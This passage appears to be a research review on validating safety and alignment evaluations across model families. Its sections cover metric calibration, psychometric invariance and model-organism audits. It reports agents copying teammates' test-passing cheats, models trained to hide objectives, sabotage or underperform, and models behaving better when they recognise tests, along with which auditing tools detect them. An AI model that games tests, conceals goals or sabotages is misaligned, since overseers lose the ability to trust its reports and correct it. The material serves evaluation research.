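When agents saw no cheats, gpt-4.1 cheated less than gpt-5.6-terra, but it cheated far more when they saw one. The first difference could be chance, since each figure comes from 78 agents, but the second is too large for that. Testing the two models without teammates' work would at best have made them look about equally safe, and might have made gpt-4.1 look safer. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in a separate experiment it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

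Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated, possibly because a cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that correct code always fails. In networks of 256 agents with unlabeled submissions, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

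Evaluators could catch some of this by testing a single agent. In many of the experiments, Vaid planted the record of teammates' graded work, and a single-agent test could do the same, though it would miss how cheating builds up over several rounds. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The ranking of models may also change with the setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

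### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety test can also measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the amount of computation used in training. Developers could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, hence the paper's title.

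A new model family is usually more capable than the last. If scores on a safety benchmark mostly rise with capability, the new family will score as safer even if its developers did nothing new to make it safer. Model size inflated a correlation in a similar way in Schaeffer and Koyejo's study of tokenisers.

When a score correlates with capability, the main problem is that it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. The score may still be right, because some safe behaviour takes skill, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion better. GPT-5 and o3 differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the five-point gap in human safety ratings cannot all come from the new safety training. To isolate the effect of that training, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Reviewers judged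 87% of the refusal-trained model's responses safe and 90% of the other's, which Yuan and colleagues treat as comparable. The model trained on safe completions was clearly more helpful.

Since 2024, several safety measures have not risen with capability. AISI's results show monitorability falling as models improve. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna cheated more than the older gpt-4.1, whether or not a cheat was in view. A measure that falls with capability creates the same problem in reverse, because a new model may look worse only because it is more capable.

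Evaluation awareness is a bigger complication now than it was for the 2024 study. More capable models recognise tests more often, and at least some of them behave better when they do. Safety scores could therefore rise with capability because models behave better everywhere or only when tested, and the correlation would look the same in both cases.

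## Testing whether a measure carries over to a new model family

To estimate whether a metric or an alignment evaluation will work on a model family that does not exist yet, researchers can treat an existing family as new and check whether a measure developed without it still works on it. Once a new family arrives, they can use a small number of human judgments of its outputs to correct the measure.

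### Leave-one-family-out validation

The first approach, leave-one-family-out validation, has four steps:

1. Collect metric scores and human scores for systems from several families.
2. Set one family aside and calibrate the metric on the rest. Calibration includes everything that could adapt the metric to particular systems, such as training it, choosing its settings and converting its scores into human quality scores.
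3. Use the calibrated metric to predict the human scores of the excluded family. Record the average error, and the share of cross-family pairs that the metric puts in the wrong order.
4. Repeat with each family excluded in turn.

In the invented example of six systems, the five that remain after excluding the new family lie on the line quality = 2 × metric score. System F has a metric score of 32.5, so the line predicts a quality of 65. Its true quality is 85, so the error is −20 points. If the researcher had instead excluded one of the five old systems, the line through the other four would have predicted its quality perfectly.

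A random split of the systems is therefore a much easier test, because nearly every excluded system still has relatives in the calibration set. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks and built three tests of 25 questions each. These tests ranked models left out of the calibration much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. But the researchers chose the excluded quarter of the models at random, and 36 of the 192 were versions of Qwen. They warn that the result does not show that the same questions will stay informative for future models.

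The number of model families limits what this kind of validation can establish. Each excluded family provides only one test of whether the metric carries over. Having people judge 10,000 of its outputs instead of 500 makes that test more precise but does not add another.

Suppose a metric passes the test on all three families tested. If metrics like it failed on 60% of families, three passes in a row would still happen 6% of the time (0.4³), so three passes cannot rule out a 60% failure rate at the 5% significance level. Ten passes cannot rule out a 25% failure rate, and ruling out a 5% rate would take 59. This calculation overstates the evidence because it assumes that the families are independent of each other and that the next one will resemble them.

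Counting models instead of families overstates how broadly a metric has been tested. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, many of them derived from very few pretrained ones. With so few families available, it makes sense to start by leaving the most distinct one out of calibration and testing the metric on it. Calibrating on autoregressive models and testing on diffusion models is a harder test than calibrating on Llama and testing on Qwen.

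### A 1999 search collection and neural search engines

Search-engine researchers have run a test of this kind. They compare search systems using a test collection, which is a set of documents, search topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Nobody can read half a million documents for every topic, so the organisers use pooling, in which assessors judge only the top results from many search systems. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

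An old test collection could underrate a new kind of system, because the system gets no credit for relevant documents that the older systems all missed. Traditional systems such as BM25 match the words of the query, whereas neural systems can find a document that expresses the same idea in other words. Some researchers therefore expected old collections to underrate neural systems.

The TREC-8 collection dates from 1999, long before such systems, and has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. Forty-one participants submitted 129 runs (ranked lists of results), and assessors judged 86,830 documents from the top 100 results of 71 runs. Soon afterwards the organisers tried a leave-one-participant-out check. They deleted the relevant documents that only one participant had found, then rescored that participant's runs. The scores of fully automatic runs hardly changed. But all the participants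 used 1990s methods, so the check could not show what would happen to a different kind of system.

Two decades later, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) returned to the collection in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* They produced three neural runs and two new BM25 runs, and added 52 old runs that had not contributed to the 1999 pool. Assessors then judged every previously unjudged document in the top 50 results of these runs, without knowing which system had found it. Of these 3,842 documents, 158 (about 4%) were relevant, and 18 topics had no new relevant documents.

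The table shows where the new runs ranked among all 134 before and after the researchers added the new judgments. The ranking uses mean average precision, which is higher when a system places relevant documents near the top.

| Run | Type | Rank, 1999 judgments | Rank, expanded judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3 | word matching, expanded query | 50 | 50 |
| monoBERT + MaxP | neural, reorders BM25's results | 52 | 51 |
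| BM25 | word matching | 76 | 74 |
| uniCOIL | neural, learned word weights | 85 | 84 |
| TCT-ColBERT | neural, compares vectors | 96 | 96 |

No neural run moved by more than one place, which shows that the old collection scored the neural runs fairly. Voorhees and colleagues emphasise the agreement between the two complete rankings, a τ of 0.993, which means that only about 30 of 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. This agreement is weaker evidence, because fewer than 400 of the pairs include a neural run.

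But the neural runs were not strong. The researchers had trained the models on a different collection and applied them without adaptation, and two of the three runs ranked below plain BM25. Better systems might have found more of the relevant documents missing from the old judgments. Voorhees and colleagues think those judgments could score a system unfairly, but consider it unlikely because the system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones. The old judgments could still be badly off on single topics. For one topic with 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and the monoBERT run rose 53 places.

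The paper attributes the collection's durability to the depth and variety of the original pool, particularly its manual runs, in which people helped with the searching. Only the manual runs had found 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents, and a pool with neural runs in their place recovered fewer than 100 of those. Yet deleting these 1,131 documents left the ranking nearly the same, with a τ of 0.98. The manual runs made the judgments more complete, but this experiment gives little sign that the ranking depended on them.

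### When missing judgments did penalise neural systems

Other collections were less fair. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues ran what amounts to a leave-one-family-out test in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020). They started from a 2019 collection whose pool included both neural and traditional systems, and simulated an older collection by keeping only the judgments that half of the traditional systems would have produced. They then did the same with half of the neural systems. They kept each research group's runs together, either in the pool or in the test, because those runs are often variants of a single system.

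The table shows how well each simulated collection reproduced the full collection's ranking of document-search systems, measured by τ averaged over ten random splits. NDCG@10 scores the first ten results, while MRR depends only on the position of the first relevant result.

| Pool built from | Systems ranked | τ, NDCG@10 | τ, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional systems | traditional | 0.77 | 0.44 |
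| Traditional systems | neural | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Neural systems | traditional | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Neural systems | neural | 0.84 | 0.64 |

With a traditional pool, the MRR ranking of neural systems was no better than chance, partly because the pool was small. There were 11 traditional runs and 27 neural ones, so pools built from half of each differed greatly in size. By MRR, the traditional pool was also poor at ranking other traditional systems. The NDCG@10 results are better evidence of bias, because the two pools ranked traditional systems equally well and the traditional pool was worse only at ranking neural systems.

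*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark that combines many search datasets, measured the size of the penalty on a collection about COVID-19. Assessors had not judged 14.4% of the top-ten results from ANCE, a neural system, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. The researchers then judged 980 of the missing documents without knowing which system had found them. With these judgments added, BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ANCE's rose from 0.654 to 0.735. The missing judgments had produced a family offset of about 0.07 against ANCE.

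A system with many missing judgments is not necessarily underrated. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) examined a collection of arguments on which BM25 beat the neural systems. The researchers suspected the same bias, but after they filled in the missing judgments, BM25 still led every neural model by at least 6.7 points out of 100. As *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains, unjudged documents distort a comparison only when they affect one kind of system more than another.

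*Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) argues that leaving unjudged documents out of the calculation does not fix the problem, because a newer method's unjudged results are more likely to be relevant than an older method's. People have to read and judge these documents, which took 980 judgments on the COVID-19 collection and 3,842 on TREC-8, a small fraction of the 86,830 that TREC-8 originally needed.

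### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a questionnaire to a group other than the one they designed it for. Their usual model of a score is

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The trait is whatever the test is meant to measure, such as extraversion, or quality in the case of a metric. The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the average score when the trait is zero. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same trait level have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. In the notation of Sühr, Dorner and colleagues,

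F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the score, ξ the trait, g the group and F the distribution.

For two systems from different families, ignoring noise, the model gives

score₁ − score₂ = (intercept₁ − intercept₂) + loading₁ × trait₁ − loading₂ × trait₂

If the families have equal intercepts (no family offset) and equal positive loadings, this reduces to loading × (trait₁ − trait₂), and the better system always scores higher. In the six-system example, both loadings are ½, but the intercepts are 0 and −10, so the metric ranks F below E.

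Unequal loadings cause a different error. Suppose both intercepts are 0, but the new family's loading is 0.4 instead of 0.5. F would then score 34 and E 40, and a new system would need a quality of 100 to match E's score. The new family's shortfall also grows with quality, from 6 points at a quality of 60 to 8.5 at 85, so adding a constant to its scores would not repair the ranking. A loading close to zero, the extreme case, would explain why VideoScore did no better than chance at choosing between two modern videos.

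To tell the two errors apart, a researcher needs at least two systems of clearly different quality from the new family, and in practice more, because human scores are noisy. With F alone, the score of 32.5 fits an intercept of −10 with a loading of 0.5 as well as it fits an intercept of 0 with a loading of 0.38.

Some social scientists regard full invariance as too strict a requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that the human survey index it builds on is not invariant across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. The objection partly applies to model rankings too, because an offset does no harm if it is small compared with the differences people want to detect, but evaluators have to measure the offset to know whether it is small enough.

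### Tests of invariance on language models

Most of this work has compared language models with people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave models a 50-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about a million people. Such questionnaires include reversed items, and the models often agreed with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", where an extravert should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

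The researchers measured this agree bias on a five-point scale. The human average was close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was within the human range but higher than 89% of people's. On a second questionnaire, none of the three models' answers grouped the items into the five personality factors found in human answers. The test therefore lacks invariance between people and these models, so the same score does not mean the same thing for both.

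Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer evidence more relevant to rankings, because they studied differences among 56 language models. They gave each model a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says. This bias works like an intercept that differs from model to model. They estimated it from the average answer to ordinary items and the average answer to reversed ones:

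trait = midpoint + ½ × (ordinary − reversed)

bias = ½ × (ordinary + reversed) − midpoint

A model that answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5 has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire without reversed items, it would appear to have a lot of the trait. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item.

Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. This is partly because the models hardly differed in the traits themselves. Bias was only weakly related to model size, and the proprietary models had less of it than the open ones but still had some. An evaluator who used a one-sided questionnaire to rank models on risk-taking, for example, would mostly rank their answering habits.

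Invariance can also depend on which model is tested. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to personality questions with those of models asked to imitate them. When the models received only demographic information, the items formed the same groups in the answers from Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b as in the human data, but some items did not fit for DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

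#### Questions that favour one family

Invariance can fail on single questions. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such questions in five benchmarks, using published answers from thousands of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. They estimated each model's abilities from all its answers, then found the questions on which some families did better or worse than expected from those abilities.

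Next they kept the half of each benchmark's questions that varied least between families, weighted to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid choosing questions that suited the models being ranked, they selected the questions using models from one set of developers and ranked models from another. For comparison, they also made 1,000 random half-length versions of each benchmark.

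The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed places, 17 to 29 points more than on the random versions. Close pairs from the same family also changed places about 10 points more often than on the random versions, so only part of the effect comes from differences between families. No family gained on every benchmark.

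Zheng and Yang do not claim the shortened benchmarks are more accurate, so nobody knows which order is right. Their results show that a lead of less than one point over a model from another family means very little. All five families are transformers, and the effect could be larger for a family with a different design.

This method can't detect a bias that affects every question equally, because it looks for questions that are unusually hard for a family compared with the family's other questions. A family underrated equally on every question would just look less able. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) runs into a related problem when it compares versions of a benchmark in different languages, because the standard test requires groups matched on ability and the language itself affects how able a model appears.

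Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a similar limit when they told models to be extra cautious during a test. A statistic that flags improbable patterns of answers detected 90% or more of the runs in which the caution applied only to some requests, but only 35% of those in which it applied to all of them. Detecting a uniform shift requires evidence from outside the test. The study used an earlier estimate of the same model's ability, which a new family does not have.

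### Construct validity

A test can treat every model family alike and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality the test is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often relied on contested concepts, such as "harmlessness".

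Poor construct validity can also create a family offset. According to the review, 21% of the benchmarks require a particular output format, which can be hard for some models. A new family that has not learned the format would lose points on a mathematics benchmark for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills like formatting separately and letting a model retry when it gets the format wrong.

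Personality-style tests can be consistent without being valid. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models answered alternative versions of the items about as consistently as people do. But according to a summary by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, the models' ranking by questionnaire score did not match their ranking by behaviour on related tasks.

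It is not even clear how many traits safety benchmarks measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single "safety" trait explained 47% of the differences between models, while three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If all eight benchmarks are averaged, a new family that is more truthful but refuses less could therefore rank high or low depending on how many of them test refusal.

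The trait identified by a statistical analysis may also not be the one researchers want to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the main factor behind a large set of benchmark scores was mostly a proxy for model size. A statistical model that explicitly included size fitted the scores better, and it predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than competing scaling-law models did. Unless the analysis accounts for size, a test of invariance could confirm that a benchmark measures size equally well in every family.

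### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

When people can judge some of the outputs, the evaluator can use their scores to correct the metric instead of assuming that it carries over. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a metric gives 1,000 outputs an average score of 0.70. People then score a random 100 of them, and their scores average 0.08 higher than the metric's on the same outputs. The corrected estimate is 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78.

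The uncertainty comes from both samples. With N outputs scored by the metric and n of them also scored by people, the standard error is approximately

√(s²_metric ÷ N + s²_difference ÷ n)

where s_metric is the standard deviation of the metric's scores and s_difference is the standard deviation of the gap between the human score and the metric score. If these are 0.20 and 0.15, the standard error is √(0.00004 + 0.000225) = 0.016, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.81.

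If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, 100 of them alone would give a standard error of 0.025. Without the metric, it would take about 236 human scores to reach 0.016. Running the metric on ten times as many outputs would lower the error only to 0.015, because most of it comes from the human sample. Increasing the number of human scores to 400 instead would lower it to 0.010.

Gao and colleagues, whose version multiplies the metric's scores by a weight λ, derive the value that gives the smallest error. For a single system it is

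λ = covariance of human and metric scores ÷ [(1 + n ÷ U) × variance of metric scores]

where U is the number of outputs that only the metric has scored. In the example it comes to 0.9, so the simple correction, which sets λ to 1, is already close to the best. With the ideal weight, the corrected estimate is never less precise than the human scores alone. Even a metric that tends to prefer worse outputs can help, because its weight can be negative. In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same small sample, and the usual intervals can be unreliable when that sample is very small.

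Each family needs its own human sample because the correction estimates that family's offset. Suppose the 0.08 correction came from an old family, and a system from a new family has a metric average of 0.66 and a true quality of 0.80. Adding 0.08 gives the new system 0.74, which ranks it below the old system's 0.78. Its own correction would be about 0.14, which would rank it above the old system. Strictly, each system needs its own sample, since the metric's error can also vary between systems within a family. Pooling a family's samples saves money if its members share roughly the same offset.

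A hundred human scores per system would not settle this comparison, though, because the standard error of the difference would be about 0.023, larger than the true gap of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.010 would take about 500 human scores and 10,000 metric scores for each system. Scoring both systems on the same inputs can reduce the number of scores needed, and Gao and colleagues found that this design was generally more efficient on translation data.

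The correction is only as good as the human scores, and for many alignment questions people cannot tell from an output whether the model behaved as intended.

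## Validating alignment evaluations on models with known properties

The truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, so researchers may have no human scores to check an alignment evaluation against. Many instead use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property, such as inventing citations on one subject, and check whether an evaluation finds that property. The researchers know which prompts bring it out, so they can measure how often it appears, but the evaluation has to find it without that knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes it as testing parts of a possible threat in artificial cases first, then moving gradually towards realistic ones.

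### Auditing games

In an auditing game, people try to discover a property that someone else has planted in a model. In an influential 2025 example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of pleasing reward models, then trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found it. Some teams must have had access to the model's internals, because one successful technique was to inspect features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. In a later game, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

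All four teams examined the same model, so the result is evidence about only one model. Anthropic used more models when it tested the audit it runs before releasing a new Claude. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results.

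The auditor classified all five models correctly, but the automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its average scores did not distinguish the other two from the benign models. The conversations included plain acts of sabotage, but these had little effect on averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

Both benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. If the team had used the released model as its only control, the agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs but also made the benign models look suspicious. A fair control therefore needs similar extra training without the planted property.

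Anthropic has cited its audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company, so checking the audits this way is valuable. But all five models came from the same version of Sonnet 4.5, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. The result is not evidence that the audit would work on a new architecture. To find out, Anthropic would have to train new saboteurs and controls with that architecture and repeat the game.

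### Detection rates in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Marks and colleagues inspired the document method.

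The researchers then trained every model not to confess. They trained half with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gave the models evasive answers to imitate, and the rest with KTO, which also penalises confessions.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under audit and usually had one extra tool. Text completion had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling had it write the user's next message, and prefilling let the auditor write the first words of the audited model's answer. Some versions of these tools included a helper model that generated many varied inputs. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

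| Tools available to the auditor | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion with helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tools without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

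Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but in 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO, although both groups had the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the document-trained models, perhaps because it prompts a model to continue documents like those it was trained on. On the conversation-trained models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had validated text completion only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated how well it works on conversation-trained ones.

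These figures do not measure how often the auditor would flag a harmless model, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. They also provide little evidence about other base models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviours in Qwen 3 14B and confirmed that they appeared, but the main audit results come from Llama alone. The researchers warn that the tools may work differently on other models.

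### The same property in different base models

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared at similar rates. They then tried to recover the quirks with tools that read or alter a model's activations.

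Largely the same training methods made the Italian food quirk easy to find in OLMo and Gemma, but for the cake-baking quirk, the ranking of methods differed substantially between the two models. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a technique validated on one base model needs testing on others. Both models are small transformers, so the study cannot show what would happen with a different kind of architecture.

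Quirks were much harder to identify in some models than in others, even though they appeared at similar rates. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Using it led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for models that the researchers had trained directly, and in 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk from another model's outputs.

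*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested another kind of transfer, across Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma models. It looked for a direction in each model's activations associated with misalignment, then used that direction to change the behaviour of models from other families. Directions from Gemma and Qwen reduced misalignment in other families. Directions from Llama had little effect on other families, although Llama responded to theirs. Changing behaviour is not the same as measuring it, but the asymmetry suggests that whether a measure transfers could depend on the model family used to develop it.

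### A test across architectures

A direct test of an alignment evaluation would plant the same property at several strengths in several architectures. Llama 3.1 8B, the mostly recurrent Qwen3.5 and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B would be a reasonable choice. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour that a person or a program can verify, such as inventing citations on one subject.
2. Train four versions of each model that show the behaviour on about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of relevant prompts. Use at least two training methods, because detection in AuditBench depended so much on the method.
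3. Add controls that have had similar training on harmless data.
4. Run the evaluation without telling the evaluators which model is which.
5. Check whether the scores follow the measured rates, first within each architecture and then across them.

With three architectures, four strengths and two training methods, the test needs 24 models plus six controls, about half as many as AuditBench. Using four strengths instead of three lowers the chance that a random ordering is correct from one in six to one in 24.

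In this invented result, a higher score means that the evaluation rates the model as more deceptive.

| Measured rate of the behaviour | Score, transformer | Score, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 5 |
| 40% | 30 | 15 |
| 60% | 40 | 25 |
| 80% | 50 | 35 |

The evaluation ranks models correctly by how often they deceive within each architecture, but it misranks three of the 12 cross-architecture pairs whose deception rates differ. For example, the diffusion model that deceives on 40% of prompts scores 15, while the transformer that deceives on 20% scores 20. At the same deception rate, diffusion models score 15 points lower than transformers, a gap equivalent to a difference of 30 percentage points in the rate.

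No published study seems to have carried out the whole design. Szablewski and colleagues varied the base model but kept the strength of each quirk roughly constant, and they recommend training at several strengths as a next step. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) varied the amount of training but used only one base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Northen and Wang trained three copies of the model to avoid decisions that irreversibly harm people or nature. They tested each copy on 22 such decisions at six levels of pressure, using, for example, a threat to shut the model down. In another test, they added an instruction to talk about sustainability but decide based on business results. The last two columns average the harmful choices over the six levels.

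| Training | Harmful choices at the highest pressure | Average | Average with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 25.0% | 97.3% |
| Lightest | 5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Middle | 18% | 2.7% | 30.9% |
| Heaviest | 32% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

The evaluation easily separated trained from untrained copies, but it ranked the three amounts of training in reverse order. It may still have been right, because the heaviest training could have produced the least robust behaviour, and the order was the same when the models answered in free text. The two heavier recipes also gave extra weight to words relevant to the decision and added stories about repairing harm, so the amount of training was not the only difference.

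The order of the three trained copies is uncertain, because each was trained only once and they made one, four and seven harmful choices out of 22 at the highest pressure. Changing the version of the software that ran the untrained model moved its average from 25.0% to 19.6%, a shift two thirds as large as the range among the trained copies. A cross-architecture test should therefore run all its models on the same software where possible, and rank them by the measured rate of the behaviour instead of the amount of training.

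A method from Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, could produce the intermediate strengths. It mixes the weights W of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

The setting q ranges from 0, where the model has none of the planted behaviour, to 1, where it has all of it. The rate of the behaviour is not proportional to q, so researchers would have to measure it at each setting. In a medical model trained to recommend aggressive treatment to young patients, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate about the same, and it dropped clearly only at 0.6 and below.

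### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

The main objection to model organisms is that a property planted by short, narrow training may differ from one that develops during ordinary training. An evaluation could then pass validation by detecting side effects of the narrow training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such side effects in 33 model organisms built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. Converting this difference into words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When identifying the general aim of the training, an automated auditor with this information did more than twice as well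 as one that could only send prompts.

Model organisms can also be erratic. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each, and a language-model judge sorted the answers into incompatible positions. If pₖ is the share of answers that take position k, then

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and e^H is the effective number of positions. A model that splits its answers evenly between two positions has an H of 0.69 and an e^H of 2. Ordinary commercial models averaged 1.06. Narrow training raised H by 0.10 to 0.85, which multiplies the number of positions by 1.1 to 2.3.

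One model organism, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. An evaluation that flags such a model may be detecting its inconsistency, and might miss a model that consistently pursues a bad goal. The two most erratic model organisms had also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, so general damage to their abilities may explain part of the result.

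One remedy is to mix ordinary data into the training, but the evidence conflicts. Mixing mostly removed the traces in activations, and in a small trial by Graham and colleagues it made two politically slanted models as consistent as the original. Szablewski and colleagues used the activation oracle to compare mixed and unmixed training eight times. Mixing made the quirk harder to find in two comparisons, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six of their comparisons. They recommend mixing the weights instead, which preserved more of the original model's abilities.

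*Pando* (2026) argues that failures on artificial cases are still informative, because a method that cannot find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a natural property that is harder to detect. This holds only if planting makes a property easier to find, and sometimes it does the opposite. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method. Those whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which translates activations into words. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have occurred because the original training damaged the models.

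A detection rate measured on damaged organisms could be too high or too low, and it is hard to predict which. Wang and colleagues also audited 163 medical models with planted biases about gender, age or race. Among those with the race bias, the activations of models that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias (a correlation of 0.49), but among those with the gender bias, the activations of models that had kept more of their chat ability revealed less (−0.40).

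Because nobody knows which way of training best imitates a future misaligned model, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model organism. This helps less if the organisms are similar internally. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared three published organisms that had learned bad behaviour in different subjects. Training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Testing an evaluation on all three may therefore be closer to running one test than three.
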